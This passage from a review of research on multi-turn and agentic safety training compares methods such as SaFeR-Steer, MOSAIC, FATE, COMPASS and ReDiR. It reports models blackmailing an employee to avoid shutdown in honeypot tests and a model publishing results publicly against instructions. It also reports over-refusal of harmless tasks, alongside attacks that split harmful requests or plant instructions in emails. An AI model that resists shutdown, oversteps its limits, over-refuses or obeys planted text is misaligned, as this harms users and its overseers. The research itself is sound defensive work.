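*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied REFUEL's objective to safety training. An attacking model and a target model hold conversations of up to five turns, and the researchers update them alternately so that the target faces new attacks as it improves. Because the target is at first too weak to supply good examples, the researchers use a safety prompt to revise its harmful replies and continue the conversations from there. A reward model scores the final conversation for both harm and helpfulness. They report that after three rounds the target did better on single-turn and multi-turn safety tests without refusing more harmless requests.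 The targets were two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Zephyr and Llama 2.

*SaFeR-Steer* is a more recent and more elaborate version of the idea, for models that hold conversations about an image. It trains Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in three stages.

The researchers first expanded single requests from existing datasets into the user's side of a conversation of up to ten turns. Some of these conversations are harmless, some spread a risky request over several mild messages, and some are deliberate attacks. They kept an attack only if it had worked on a fixed target model.

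The next stage fine-tuned the policy on filtered dialogues. One model rewrote each user message to fit the conversation so far, and a stronger model wrote replies under safety guidelines. A judge scored every turn. A dialogue stayed in the training set only if its least safe reply passed a threshold and its replies were helpful enough on average. This left 12,934 dialogues averaging 6.2 turns. The policy learned to reproduce the stronger model's replies, so at this stage it still trained on histories it hadn't written.

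Reinforcement learning then used live conversations between the policy and a tutor model. The tutor scored each of the policy's replies for safety, usefulness and accuracy about the image, then wrote the next user message. After a refusal, that message tried a new approach, and after a harmful answer, it requested more detail. The policy held five conversations from each of 2,000 starting points. Training made all of the policy's replies in a conversation more likely if the conversation scored above the average for its group of five, and less likely if it scored below.

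### One failure in ten turns

The reward for a conversation combines its worst turn with its average turn. If $r_t$ is the tutor's overall score for turn $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward over $T$ turns is

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Suppose nine replies in a ten-turn conversation score 1 and one unsafe reply scores 0. The plain average is 0.9, which looks good. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$.

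The difference matters when the trainer compares conversations within a group. If the other four conversations are perfect, the group's average reward is 0.89, and the failed conversation gets a weight of $0.45 - 0.89 = -0.44$. With the plain average as the reward, its weight would be only $0.90 - 0.98 = -0.08$. The minimum term makes the penalty more than five times as strong and keeps a long conversation from diluting a single failure.

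It also means that a second failure lowers the reward very little, because the minimum is already zero. Two failures in ten turns give a reward of 0.40, just 0.05 below the reward for one. After its first mistake, the policy has much less to gain from recovering, although recovery is what it most needs to practice, according to the argument from covariate shift.

The researchers measured each component's contribution by removing it from the 3-billion-parameter version, which passes the multi-turn safety test 55.5% of the time. Removing either the combined reward or the tutor's adaptive messages lowered the pass rate to 51.1%, and removing the fine-tuning stage lowered it to 24.5%. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes a similar experience, in which its researchers first tried reinforcement learning alone and then added a step that taught the model to recognize and refuse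 harmful queries.

These results are in some tension with the theory. Fine-tuning on another model's dialogues raised the pass rate from 12.6% to 41.6%, and reinforcement learning added another 14 points. Covariate shift may account for some of those 14 points, but most of the total improvement came from training on fixed conversations that the policy had not written.

### Single-turn training on a multi-turn test

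The main evidence for this view is a comparison with models trained on single-turn data using other teams' methods. The table gives the safety pass rates for the three strongest of these methods.

| Model size | Training | Single-turn tests | Multi-turn tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 48.3% | 12.6% |
| 3B | TIS (single-turn) | 73.2% | 26.9% |
| 3B | SPA-VL (single-turn) | 73.5% | 23.8% |
| 3B | SaFeR-VLM (single-turn) | 72.0% | 32.4% |
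| 3B | *SaFeR-Steer* (multi-turn) | 81.8% | 55.6% |
| 7B | None | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| 7B | TIS (single-turn) | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| 7B | SPA-VL (single-turn) | 77.1% | 37.3% |
| 7B | SaFeR-VLM (single-turn) | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| 7B | *SaFeR-Steer* (multi-turn) | 87.9% | 64.9% |

The 3-billion-parameter models trained with TIS and SPA-VL fall from about 73% to about 25%, which the researchers call a collapse. Multi-turn training, by contrast, gave the best results even on single-turn tests, so switching to conversations may not worsen results on direct requests.

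But the collapse is partly an effect of the tests. A single reply passes if it gets the top safety score of 3. A conversation passes only if its replies average at least 2.8 for safety and also meet a threshold for helpfulness. The original 3-billion-parameter model, which had no safety training, also falls by 36 points between the two tests. Compared with that model, TIS adds 25 points on the single-turn tests and 14 on the multi-turn ones, so more than half of its benefit carried over. The 7-billion-parameter SaFeR-VLM model gained 18 points on the single-turn tests and 31 on the multi-turn ones. On the multi-turn tests, it also did better than the same base model after multi-turn fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, which passed 50.3% of the time.

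The safety score also depends on how a model refuses. The judge's instructions reserve the top score of 3 for a firm, neutral refusal, give 2 to a correct refusal with a lecture, and give 0 or 1 to a bare "no". If a model gives nine ideal replies and one bare refusal that scores 0, its average is 2.7 and the conversation fails the safety test, although no reply was harmful. The tutor in *SaFeR-Steer* gave its highest scores to refusals that offered an alternative, so the policy was trained toward a style close to the one the judge scores highest. Other methods may have taught blunter refusals.

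Other measures suggest that the gains go beyond style. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply fell from 82% to 32% for the smaller model and from 68% to 28% for the larger one. This comparison covers only the original and fully trained models, so we can't use it to judge how single-turn training would have done. On SafeMT, a test from another team, the attack success rate against the smaller model fell from 25.6% to 6.2% in two-turn conversations, but only from 33.5% to 20.8% in eight-turn ones. Training gave much less protection in the longer conversations, even though most of the training conversations had more than four turns.

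### Did the two training sets match?

In the comparison with other teams' methods, the content of the training data, the model that wrote the replies, and the training algorithm all differ. *SaFeR-Steer* also includes an internal comparison that should have fewer confounding differences. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model on either single-turn or multi-turn data and ran the multi-turn tests on each version.

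| Training data | Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Single-turn | Fine-tuning | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| Single-turn | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| Multi-turn | Fine-tuning | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Multi-turn | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 70.2% |

Multi-turn data did better than single-turn data by 20 points after fine-tuning and 38 points after both stages. Reinforcement learning on single turns made the model worse, and on one of the five test sets its safety fell from 18.3% to 6.3%. We would expect this if learning to do well on isolated requests had made the policy worse at longer conversations.

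However, the researchers don't say where the single-turn examples in this comparison came from, how many there were, or which model wrote the replies. Even if the two sets had the same number of examples, the single-turn set would give the model less than a sixth as many replies to learn from, because the 12,934 dialogues average 6.2 turns each, or about 80,000 replies in total. The multi-turn replies had also passed a strict filter for safety and helpfulness, and the multi-turn tests came from a similar process of expanding single requests. Any of these differences could produce part of the gap.

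The comparison supports the claim that this way of making and using multi-turn data worked much better than the team's single-turn alternative. It can't establish that the policy needed to see earlier turns, which is what matters for choosing a unit of training data. A fair test would train one model on a teacher's replies with their conversation histories and another on the same replies as standalone exchanges, excluding from both sets any replies that make no sense alone.

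### Whole histories with one reply to judge

A developer can also give the model the whole conversation as context and still train it on one reply at a time. Miah and colleagues do this in their August 2026 method, which is called TRACE, like the October method. They unroll each conversation into one trajectory per user message. A single request is a trajectory of length one, so the same training covers both formats.

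Before each reply, the model writes a short analysis of the conversation. It lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation, and scores the plausibility of both an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent. It then rates the risk from 1 to 5 and decides whether to answer, answer with limits or decline. The training data includes 4,000 attack conversations and 2,400 ordinary ones. Another 600 harmless conversations cover sensitive topics, to discourage the model from refusing whenever a topic sounds dangerous. Fine-tuning teaches the model this format. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate risk ratings, correct detection of manipulation, and replies that suit the situation. None of these rewards depends on what happens in later turns.

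Training lowered the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9% to 14.5%. Two of the seven were types of attack absent from the training data, and their success rates fell from 81% and 48% to about 20%. (The October *TRACE*, which used only 400 single-turn examples, reached 27.1% on the same base model, but against different attacks and with a different judge.) The trained model fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests that sound risky, about the same as before training. In attack conversations, it chose to answer normally 97% of the time at the first turn and to decline 76% of the time at the seventh, which suggests it was using the conversation history.

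The training also protected against attacks made in a single request. An automated attacker with ten attempts at each harmful goal succeeded 38.3% of the time, down from 90.8%. On Qwen3-8B, the same training cut this rate from 95.8% to 16.7%.

The histories in this training set were fixed and came from attacks on three existing models. According to the argument from covariate shift, this should have been a serious handicap, but it may not have been, because those models often gave in. Their conversations contain concessions that a careful model's conversations lack, so the policy could be trained to decline after a concession. If so, which histories a training set contains may matter more than whether the current policy wrote them.

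The results don't show how much of the improvement came from conversations and how much from written reasoning. Two earlier defenses, trained on multi-turn attacks without such reasoning, let through 44.4% and 37.5% of attacks. STAIR, which learned to reason about the safety of individual prompts, let through 31.4%. But it also over-refused heavily, fully answering only 53% of the harmless requests, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor single-turn training either.

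Some evidence favors judging single turns, although it concerns guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe replies. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, trained two guards with the same base model and the same number of examples. One learned from full conversations, and the other from data labeled at the first unsafe reply. The second guard wrongly flagged 27% of safe cases, compared with 46% for the first, and its accuracy was 3.3 points higher. The researchers suggest that labeling a whole conversation as unsafe makes it harder for the guard to tell the unsafe reply from the harmless turns before it.

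### Costs for other abilities

Developers also need to know whether conversational data weakens a model's existing abilities. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose training data consists mostly of single exchanges. In the test, a model answers the same question twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation, and a judge picks the better answer. A score of 50% means the conversation made no difference, and a lower score means it made the answer worse. The fine-tuned Olmo model scored 30.1%.

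Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to the fine-tuning data raised this score to 42.9%. But accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.3% to 76.7%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Preference tuning with the same number of conversations raised the conversation score from 35.0% to 41.2%, while IFEval accuracy fell by only about one point and MMLU accuracy rose slightly.

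The researchers suspect that fine-tuning is more sensitive than preference tuning to the quality of the model that generated the data. A policy that copies replies also copies their weaknesses, whereas preference tuning uses only the difference between a better reply and a worse one. An experiment in their appendix, which supports this explanation, cut each conversation in a mixed synthetic set down to a single turn and trained on the result.

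| Training stage | Added data | Conversation score | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | 30.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuning | Cut to one turn | 40.2% | 73.0% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuning | Up to eight turns | 41.9% | 72.8% | 63.2% |
| Preference tuning | None | 35.0% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| Preference tuning | Cut to one turn | 38.9% | 83.4% | 68.0% |
| Preference tuning | Up to eight turns | 40.9% | 83.2% | 68.1% |

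In fine-tuning, the one-turn version harmed knowledge at least as much as the full conversations did, and harmed instruction following about as much, so the conversational format probably didn't cause the harm. The format doesn't account for most of the benefit either. The full conversations raised the conversation score by 11.8 points, and the one-turn version raised it by 10.1. On a related measure, which compares the model's answers with those of a fixed stronger model, the one-turn version's gain was about two-thirds as large.

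Graf and colleagues' numbers support their conclusion that multi-turn data helps more than extra chat data does, but the difference is fairly small. Their test measures the quality of answers to harmless questions, and each final question makes sense without the earlier turns. Safety may depend more on history, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over messages that mean little on their own. Making the same cut to the *SaFeR-Steer* dialogues would show how much of their 20-point advantage in fine-tuning remains without the earlier turns.

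## The view that agents need training on full runs with tool calls

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In the disk-space example from the first section, the harm came from a deletion that the closing message didn't reveal. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can also refuse a request in words while still issuing the tool call that carries it out. Training based only on the closing message misses both failures.

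Acceptable steps can also add up to an unacceptable result. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing the file to a stranger is not. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a destructive task into requests that each look routine, so that the goal becomes clear only when the last action is considered together with the earlier ones.

Some researchers conclude that agents need training on runs that include tool calls and their results. They differ on which parts of a run to grade and which outputs to change. Four methods from 2026 show the main options.

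### Comparing complete runs

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, which makes refusal one of the agent's tools. At each step the agent writes a plan and can add a safety check. It then calls an ordinary tool, gives a final answer, or calls the refusal tool, which ends the run. Because the safety check is optional, training also affects how often the agent writes one.

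The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks in 349 environments. It includes harmful tasks, harmless ones, and tasks that an agent can do safely or unsafely. The policy attempts each task four times. A judge model then reads the complete runs, including the agent's reasoning, and compares them in all six pairs. A run gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie. Other parts of the reward favor correct formatting and penalize long outputs. As in *SaFeR-Steer*, reinforcement learning then adjusts every output in a run according to how the run's score compares with the average for its group of four.

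Comparing runs can provide a training signal even when labeling them individually does not. If a judge labels all four runs acceptable, they get the same score, so none is above average and the policy learns nothing from them. Suppose the judge instead compares the runs in pairs, and one beats the other three, two tie with each other, and one loses every time. The scores are then 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so training reinforces the best run and discourages the worst.

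The weakness of this scheme is that the four scores always add up to 6, whatever the quality of the runs. If all four runs are unsafe, the least bad one still scores above average, so training makes it more likely.

Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models and tested them on tasks from other sources. Two of the columns below come from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that use similar tools. The other two come from Agent Security Bench, which includes indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads during a legitimate task. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

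| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Indirect injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

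The effect depended on the model. Phi-4 had refused far too many harmless tasks, and training corrected much of that, but it also made the model less safe by most measures. The judge's instructions may partly explain this, because they favor helping in borderline cases.

Results also varied between training runs with identical settings. Across six more runs, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm, which uses a scale of 0 to 1, ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. Every run improved on the original model's 0.18, but a difference of a few hundredths between two single runs means little.

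The variation between repeated runs matters for working out which part of the method helped. Without the separate safety check, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks, well below the range of 75% to 94% in the six repeated runs. With simple labels in place of the comparisons, it refused 79%, which is within that range, and only its resistance to indirect injection and its performance on harmless tasks were clearly worse. GPT-4o, which the researchers could not train, went from refusing no harmful AgentHarm tasks to refusing 92% when they gave it the safety prompt and the refusal tool, though it also began to refuse 19% of harmless tasks. An agent may therefore gain a lot from having a clear way to stop, whether or not it has trained on full runs.

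### Repairing the agent's own failures

A judge can rank a policy's runs, but it doesn't produce a better one. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) try to create better runs with FATE, a method that has the policy correct its own failures.

The policy first attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks score each run from 0 to 1 on four things: security, completion of the user's task, avoidance of needless refusal, and valid use of tools. For each failed run, the same policy receives the task, the run and its scores, and writes eight corrected runs. The researchers reset the environment, execute each corrected run and score it with the same checks.

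In one example, the user asks the agent to copy an arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email also contains a planted instruction to send the note to an outsider, and the agent prepares to do so. A good repair updates the note and ignores the planted instruction. A repair that refuses the whole task would be secure but useless. The method discards it because repairs of legitimate tasks under attack must score at least 0.6 for task completion. The method then drops any repair if another one scores at least as well on all four measures and better on at least one.

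If several repairs remain, the method ranks them by

$$\sum_m w_m z_m - \lambda \max_m w_m (1 - z_m)$$

where $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$ and $w_m$ is its weight. The second term penalizes the largest weighted shortfall. For tasks under attack, the weights are 0.35 for security, 0.30 for task completion, 0.15 for avoiding needless refusal and 0.20 for valid tool use. Suppose one repair scores 1, 0.6, 1 and 1, and another scores 0.9, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.8. The first has the higher weighted sum, 0.88 against 0.865. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty lowers it to 0.76 and the second to 0.82, so the more balanced repair wins.

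The policy trains on the selected repairs with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning that uses the same ranking score. The whole process runs twice, so the second round works on failures that the first left unfixed or created. The table compares this method with several simpler ways to use the same failures, with results for Qwen3-8B on AgentHarm and on AgentDojo, a test of indirect prompt injection.

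| Training | Injections that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Copying the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Repairs without filtering | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| The most secure repair only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

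Choosing repairs by security alone blocked nearly as many injections as the full method, but the agent completed far fewer of the users' tasks. The policy's own repairs worked somewhat better than a stronger model's, which fits the covariate shift argument in the previous section. More than half of the injections still succeeded after training.

The paper's reported reductions of 33.5% in attack success and 82.6% in harmful compliance are relative to the untrained model, although its abstract presents them as gains over strong baselines. The best alternative on AgentDojo, a runtime filter that needs no training, let through 55.2% of injections, only 1.2 points more than FATE. Some of the smaller comparisons are also doubtful. For example, the results for using a quarter of the usual number of checks match those for removing the checks on repairs to three decimal places on all four measures.

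Oddly, the context for each repair in the training examples contains the failed run and its scores, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The policy is trained to correct a known mistake but tested on whether it avoids making one. The results suggest that the skill carries over, though Yin and colleagues don't test whether removing the failed run from the context would work better.

### Correcting the step where a run goes wrong

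Both of those methods grade whole runs, whereas *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains on individual steps. Its agents answer questions by writing search queries, extracting evidence from the results and composing an answer. Running the models as search agents raised their rate of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, from 45.9% to 52.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.1% to 27.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

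To find where runs go wrong, the method explores a tree of the many ways an agent could pursue each harmful request. A scoring model guides the exploration by estimating how likely each intermediate step is to lead to harm, and it also rates the final answers. Each step then gets a risk score based on the answers it led to. In a run that ends in a harmful answer, the first step with a risk score of at least 0.7 counts as the point where the run went wrong.

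The method builds preference pairs at that step, at the next one and at the final answer. In each pair, the rejected option is the agent's actual output, and the preferred option is a safer alternative that the model wrote for the same history. The alternative can be a safer action instead of a refusal. In one example, the user requests a statement that demeans homeless people, and the agent searches for stereotypes about homelessness. In the corrected step, the agent searches for the causes of homelessness. The training set combines 2,000 harmful requests with 8,000 ordinary questions.

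The harmful-answer rate fell to 18.0% for Qwen and 14.6% for Llama. *SafeSearch*, an earlier method that used about nine times as many training questions, had rates of 20.0% and 24.8%. Shen and colleagues also compared, on Qwen, COMPASS with two simpler uses of their data. The last column below is the average share of factual questions answered correctly on three other tests.

| Training | Harmful answers | Correct factual answers |
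|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 28.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the safer alternatives | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| Preference pairs at the final answer only | 26.3% | 30.4% |
| Preference pairs at risky steps (COMPASS) | 18.0% | 35.3% |

This is the most direct evidence here for training on intermediate steps, since the two preference-tuned versions differ mainly in where their pairs come from. Still, pairs from the final answer alone produced about three-quarters of the reduction in harmful answers.

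However, on harmful requests, the agent trained only on final answers took about four steps on average, while the COMPASS agent took about three. The paper suggests that preferences over final answers may teach an agent to refuse only after it has retrieved a lot of material. A late refusal may be good enough for a search agent, because reading a web page rarely harms anyone, but an agent that can delete files or send money may do harm before it refuses.

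### Acting on a request that arrives in pieces

Many models would refuse a destructive task if the user stated it plainly, but will carry it out when it is split into parts. Dai and colleagues' method, ReDiR, uses the plainly stated task to teach the model how to handle the split one.

One method starts with harmful tasks that an attacker has split across several user messages. The agent runs until it has received the last message but has not yet responded, and cases where the harm has already happened are discarded. For each remaining case, the same model receives the whole task in one statement, with the same system instructions and tool descriptions, and generates several responses. One that is safe and ends the run through a valid action is chosen as the training target for the original, divided conversation.

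The amount of training depends on what the model already does. If it would stop safely, the example adds no correction. If it decides to refuse but doesn't issue the action that ends the run, training covers only that action. Otherwise, training covers the complete target, with extra weight on its first 16 tokens and on the tokens that select the action. Training also includes harmless conversations, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's responses.

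Training leaves the model that chooses the actions unchanged and creates an *encoder*, a lightly modified copy of that model. Before every action, the encoder reads the history and condenses it into eight vectors. The system adds these to the original model's input, where they steer its next output.

The training examples came from 55 tasks that all involved a file system. The table below covers 295 tasks in eight other settings, such as databases and shopping sites.

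| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% |

The trained system refused none of 50 harmless tasks. Attack success stayed between 6.7% and 10% on 30 tasks when the researchers added up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one. The gains were much smaller on AgentDojo, where the attack comes from planted instructions rather than from the user, with attack success on Qwen3.5-9B falling from 20.7% to 13.1%.

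These results bear on the view that training on single responses can be enough. The safe behavior came from the model's response to a single, complete request, so the model could already recognize the harm. But before training, the same model had carried out most of the divided attacks, so this recognition did not transfer to them without further training. In terms of the October *TRACE* theorem, the transfer slack between the complete and divided versions was large, and training on the divided version reduced it.

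The attack success rate depended heavily on which model generated the targets. With targets from Qwen3.5-9B itself, none of 30 attacks on that model succeeded. The rate was 3.3% with targets from the larger Qwen3.5-27B and 36.7% with targets from Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model from another company. Dai and colleagues think a frozen model is easier to steer toward responses it would naturally give. This may not apply to methods that update the model directly, since preference pairs generated with Qwen worked well on Llama in the COMPASS experiments.

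### What whole-run scores and step labels teach

All four methods use histories with tool calls, but they differ in what they grade and what they change.

| Method | What the judge or checks grade | Which outputs training changes |
|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | Complete runs, in pairs | Every output in the run |
| FATE | Complete repaired runs | The repaired run |
| COMPASS | Final answers and intermediate steps | Single steps where risk appears |
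| ReDiR | A response to the task stated at once | The action after the last user message |

Only MOSAIC and FATE train on full runs in the strict sense. COMPASS and ReDiR put the history in the context and correct one output at a time, much as the August 2026 TRACE method did for conversations. COMPASS and ReDiR's success supports including tool calls and results in training, but not the stronger claim that every output in a run needs training.

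A whole-run score can capture harm that no single step reveals. It also lets the policy find its own way to a safe result, since no one has to specify the right action at each step. The cost is that the score doesn't identify the step that mattered. *SafeBranch* (2026) describes this problem in preference tuning for embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated spaces. If $a_t^+$ and $a_t^-$ are the actions in a safe and an unsafe run, and $h_t^+$ and $h_t^-$ are the histories before them, training on whole runs widens the margin

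$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+) - \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid h_t^-)$$

When training compares a safe full run with an unsafe one, changing any step can widen the margin between them. Suppose the runs have 20 steps and only step 8, where the agent should wipe a dirty plate, affects safety. Training can make the safe run more likely through the other 19 steps and barely change step 8. In one example from *SafeBranch*, an agent trained this way put a peach on the dirty plate without wiping it and then stopped. The proposed remedy is to compare two actions after the same history, at the step that affects safety, so that the margin depends only on those two actions.

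Whole-run scores can also miss early steps. Suppose an agent collects private records for nine steps and then refuses to send them. A judge that reads only the ending would reward the whole run, including the collecting. A judge that reads everything might fail the run if it detects the problem in a long record, but the penalty would then also apply to the refusal. The agent could learn from such runs that refusing late is bad without learning that it should have refused earlier.

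The same kind of score can lead to blanket refusal, because an agent that refuses every task never takes an unsafe action. Suppose an agent attempts a set of legitimate tasks, takes an unsafe action in 10% of runs and completes 60% of the tasks. If the reward is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, attempting the tasks earns 0.9 on average and refusing them all earns 1. If safety and completion each count for half of the reward, attempting earns $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$ and refusing earns 0.5. MOSAIC's judge and FATE's thresholds both penalize needless refusal for this reason, although Qwen3-4B-Thinking still refused more harmless tasks after MOSAIC training than before. Rewarding completion also carries a risk, because the policy may complete tasks by means its designers did not want.

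*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses training data to teach refusal to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. Its supervised examples include ordinary tasks, tasks where a danger appears in the environment and the agent continues safely, and a smaller set of directly harmful requests that the agent refuses. An agent trained only on the refusals could learn to stop at any sign of danger, even when the user's goal is legitimate. The reinforcement learning stage then divides each run's credit among its steps, so that a long run doesn't count for more than a short one. This keeps 40-step runs from outweighing a refusal at the first step, but one disastrous action in a 40-step run then gets only a fortieth of the run's penalty.

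Step labels avoid this dilution. They can teach an agent to stop at the first sign of trouble without discouraging the harmless steps before it. But their quality depends on what the labeler knows. If each step of an attack split into parts is acceptable given what came before, a labeler who sees only the history will correctly approve every step until the last. COMPASS avoids this problem by labeling each step based on the answers it leads to, but the same search could be harmless in another conversation. Labels that rely too heavily on the outcome may therefore teach an agent to avoid harmless actions that sometimes come before harm.

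Step labels can also make an agent too cautious if the safe examples are mostly refusals or retreats. Fine-tuning on the safer alternatives in COMPASS gave the lowest rate of harmful answers, but the resulting agent answered fewer factual questions correctly than the untrained one. The preference-tuned version stayed more useful, perhaps because 80% of its training data came from ordinary questions. Shen and colleagues did not test it on harmless questions that sound dangerous, so we don't know how often it refuses those.

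Some of what an agent needs to learn may not have to go into the model. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses completed runs to improve both the model and the software around it, mainly a safety prompt and a library of short written procedures that the agent consults. On Qwen3.5-4B, reinforcement learning with whole-run rewards but without these aids raised the AgentHarm harm score from 56.5 to 63.8 out of 100. Improving the written procedures without training the model lowered the score to 16.8, and doing both lowered it to 12.3, so most of the gain came from text in the agent's context. Doing both also lowered performance on harmless AgentHarm tasks, from 83.1 to 71.3.

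### Instructions forgotten over long runs

The agents in these experiments work for minutes at most on a typical task, but developers now have models that work for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it also published them on a public GitHub page because the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission.

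OpenAI paused access to the model. It then built new tests from the incidents, gave users more control over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops and can pause it. OpenAI added the monitor because each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something no one would have approved.

The company also changed the training. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and a model trained to remember them stayed aligned through longer runs. This suggests a different reason for training on long runs from those behind the four methods above. A model may follow an instruction not to publish something when the instruction is recent, but publish it hours later because it has lost track of the instruction. More examples of refusal would not fix that, and neither would short runs, where the instruction is always recent.

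OpenAI doesn't report how long the runs were, how much the model's memory for instructions improved, or how much longer it stayed aligned. After making all the changes, OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks that followed. But the monitor and other safeguards were also in place by then, so it's unclear how much the training contributed. The published experiments don't provide this evidence either. The COMPASS agents, for example, stop after at most six rounds of search, so their original instructions are never far back in the context.

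## The view that content and variety matter more than format

In the October *TRACE* experiments, the same 400 short examples gave much better protection under a different training objective. Other researchers instead change what the examples contain. They think a model that has learned why some actions are wrong can apply those reasons in both chats and agent runs, and that training on many kinds of situations keeps it from tying good behavior to just one kind.

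Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe reducing Claude's misbehavior in a set of agent tests. A small set of chats worked as well as a far larger set of examples modeled on the tests.

### A gap in Claude 4's safety training

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot evaluation because it gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Two other honeypots tested whether a model would sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

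Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behavior. Safety training might have encouraged it by accident, the behavior might have spread from training on other skills, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough when people mostly used models to chat. They suggest that in an agent scenario, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories often do.

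Results from a version of the sabotage test gave this idea some support. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, so its safety training seemed to be tied partly to the Claude character. But it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. The researchers note that misbehavior kept falling during later reinforcement learning, even in a model without their improvements. However, that run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it doesn't rule out that training on coding or other skills contributed to the original problem.

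### Examples close to the test

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI declined the unethical option. Average misbehavior on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the honeypots.

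Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe this model, like Claude, was a poor judge of how an AI should behave in such situations.

Next they kept the same kind of scenario but changed the replies. When generating the transcripts, they added instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation begins. The best version told the AI to think carefully about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the resulting replies.

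In one transcript made without the extra instructions, the AI spends most of its reply on boat safety and its assigned goals before it declines to sabotage a rival system. In another, made with the instructions, the AI reasons that changing performance data would falsify records and that it should challenge an unfair decision through proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but the second explains its reasons more fully. Training on replies like the second cut misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% when the dataset grew to 85 million tokens. The reasoning was in the visible reply because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking.

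Training on close copies of a test can remove the behavior the test detects while leaving the wider problem in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and its blackmail rate was then near zero. But it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

To make a dataset less like the tests, the researchers gave the dilemma to the user. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much disruption an automated defense should be allowed to risk without human approval. The AI explains the risks on each side, suggests ways to speed up human approval, and recommends that the grid's operations staff and leadership take part in the decision, but it doesn't name a threshold. It has no tools and no goal of its own to protect.

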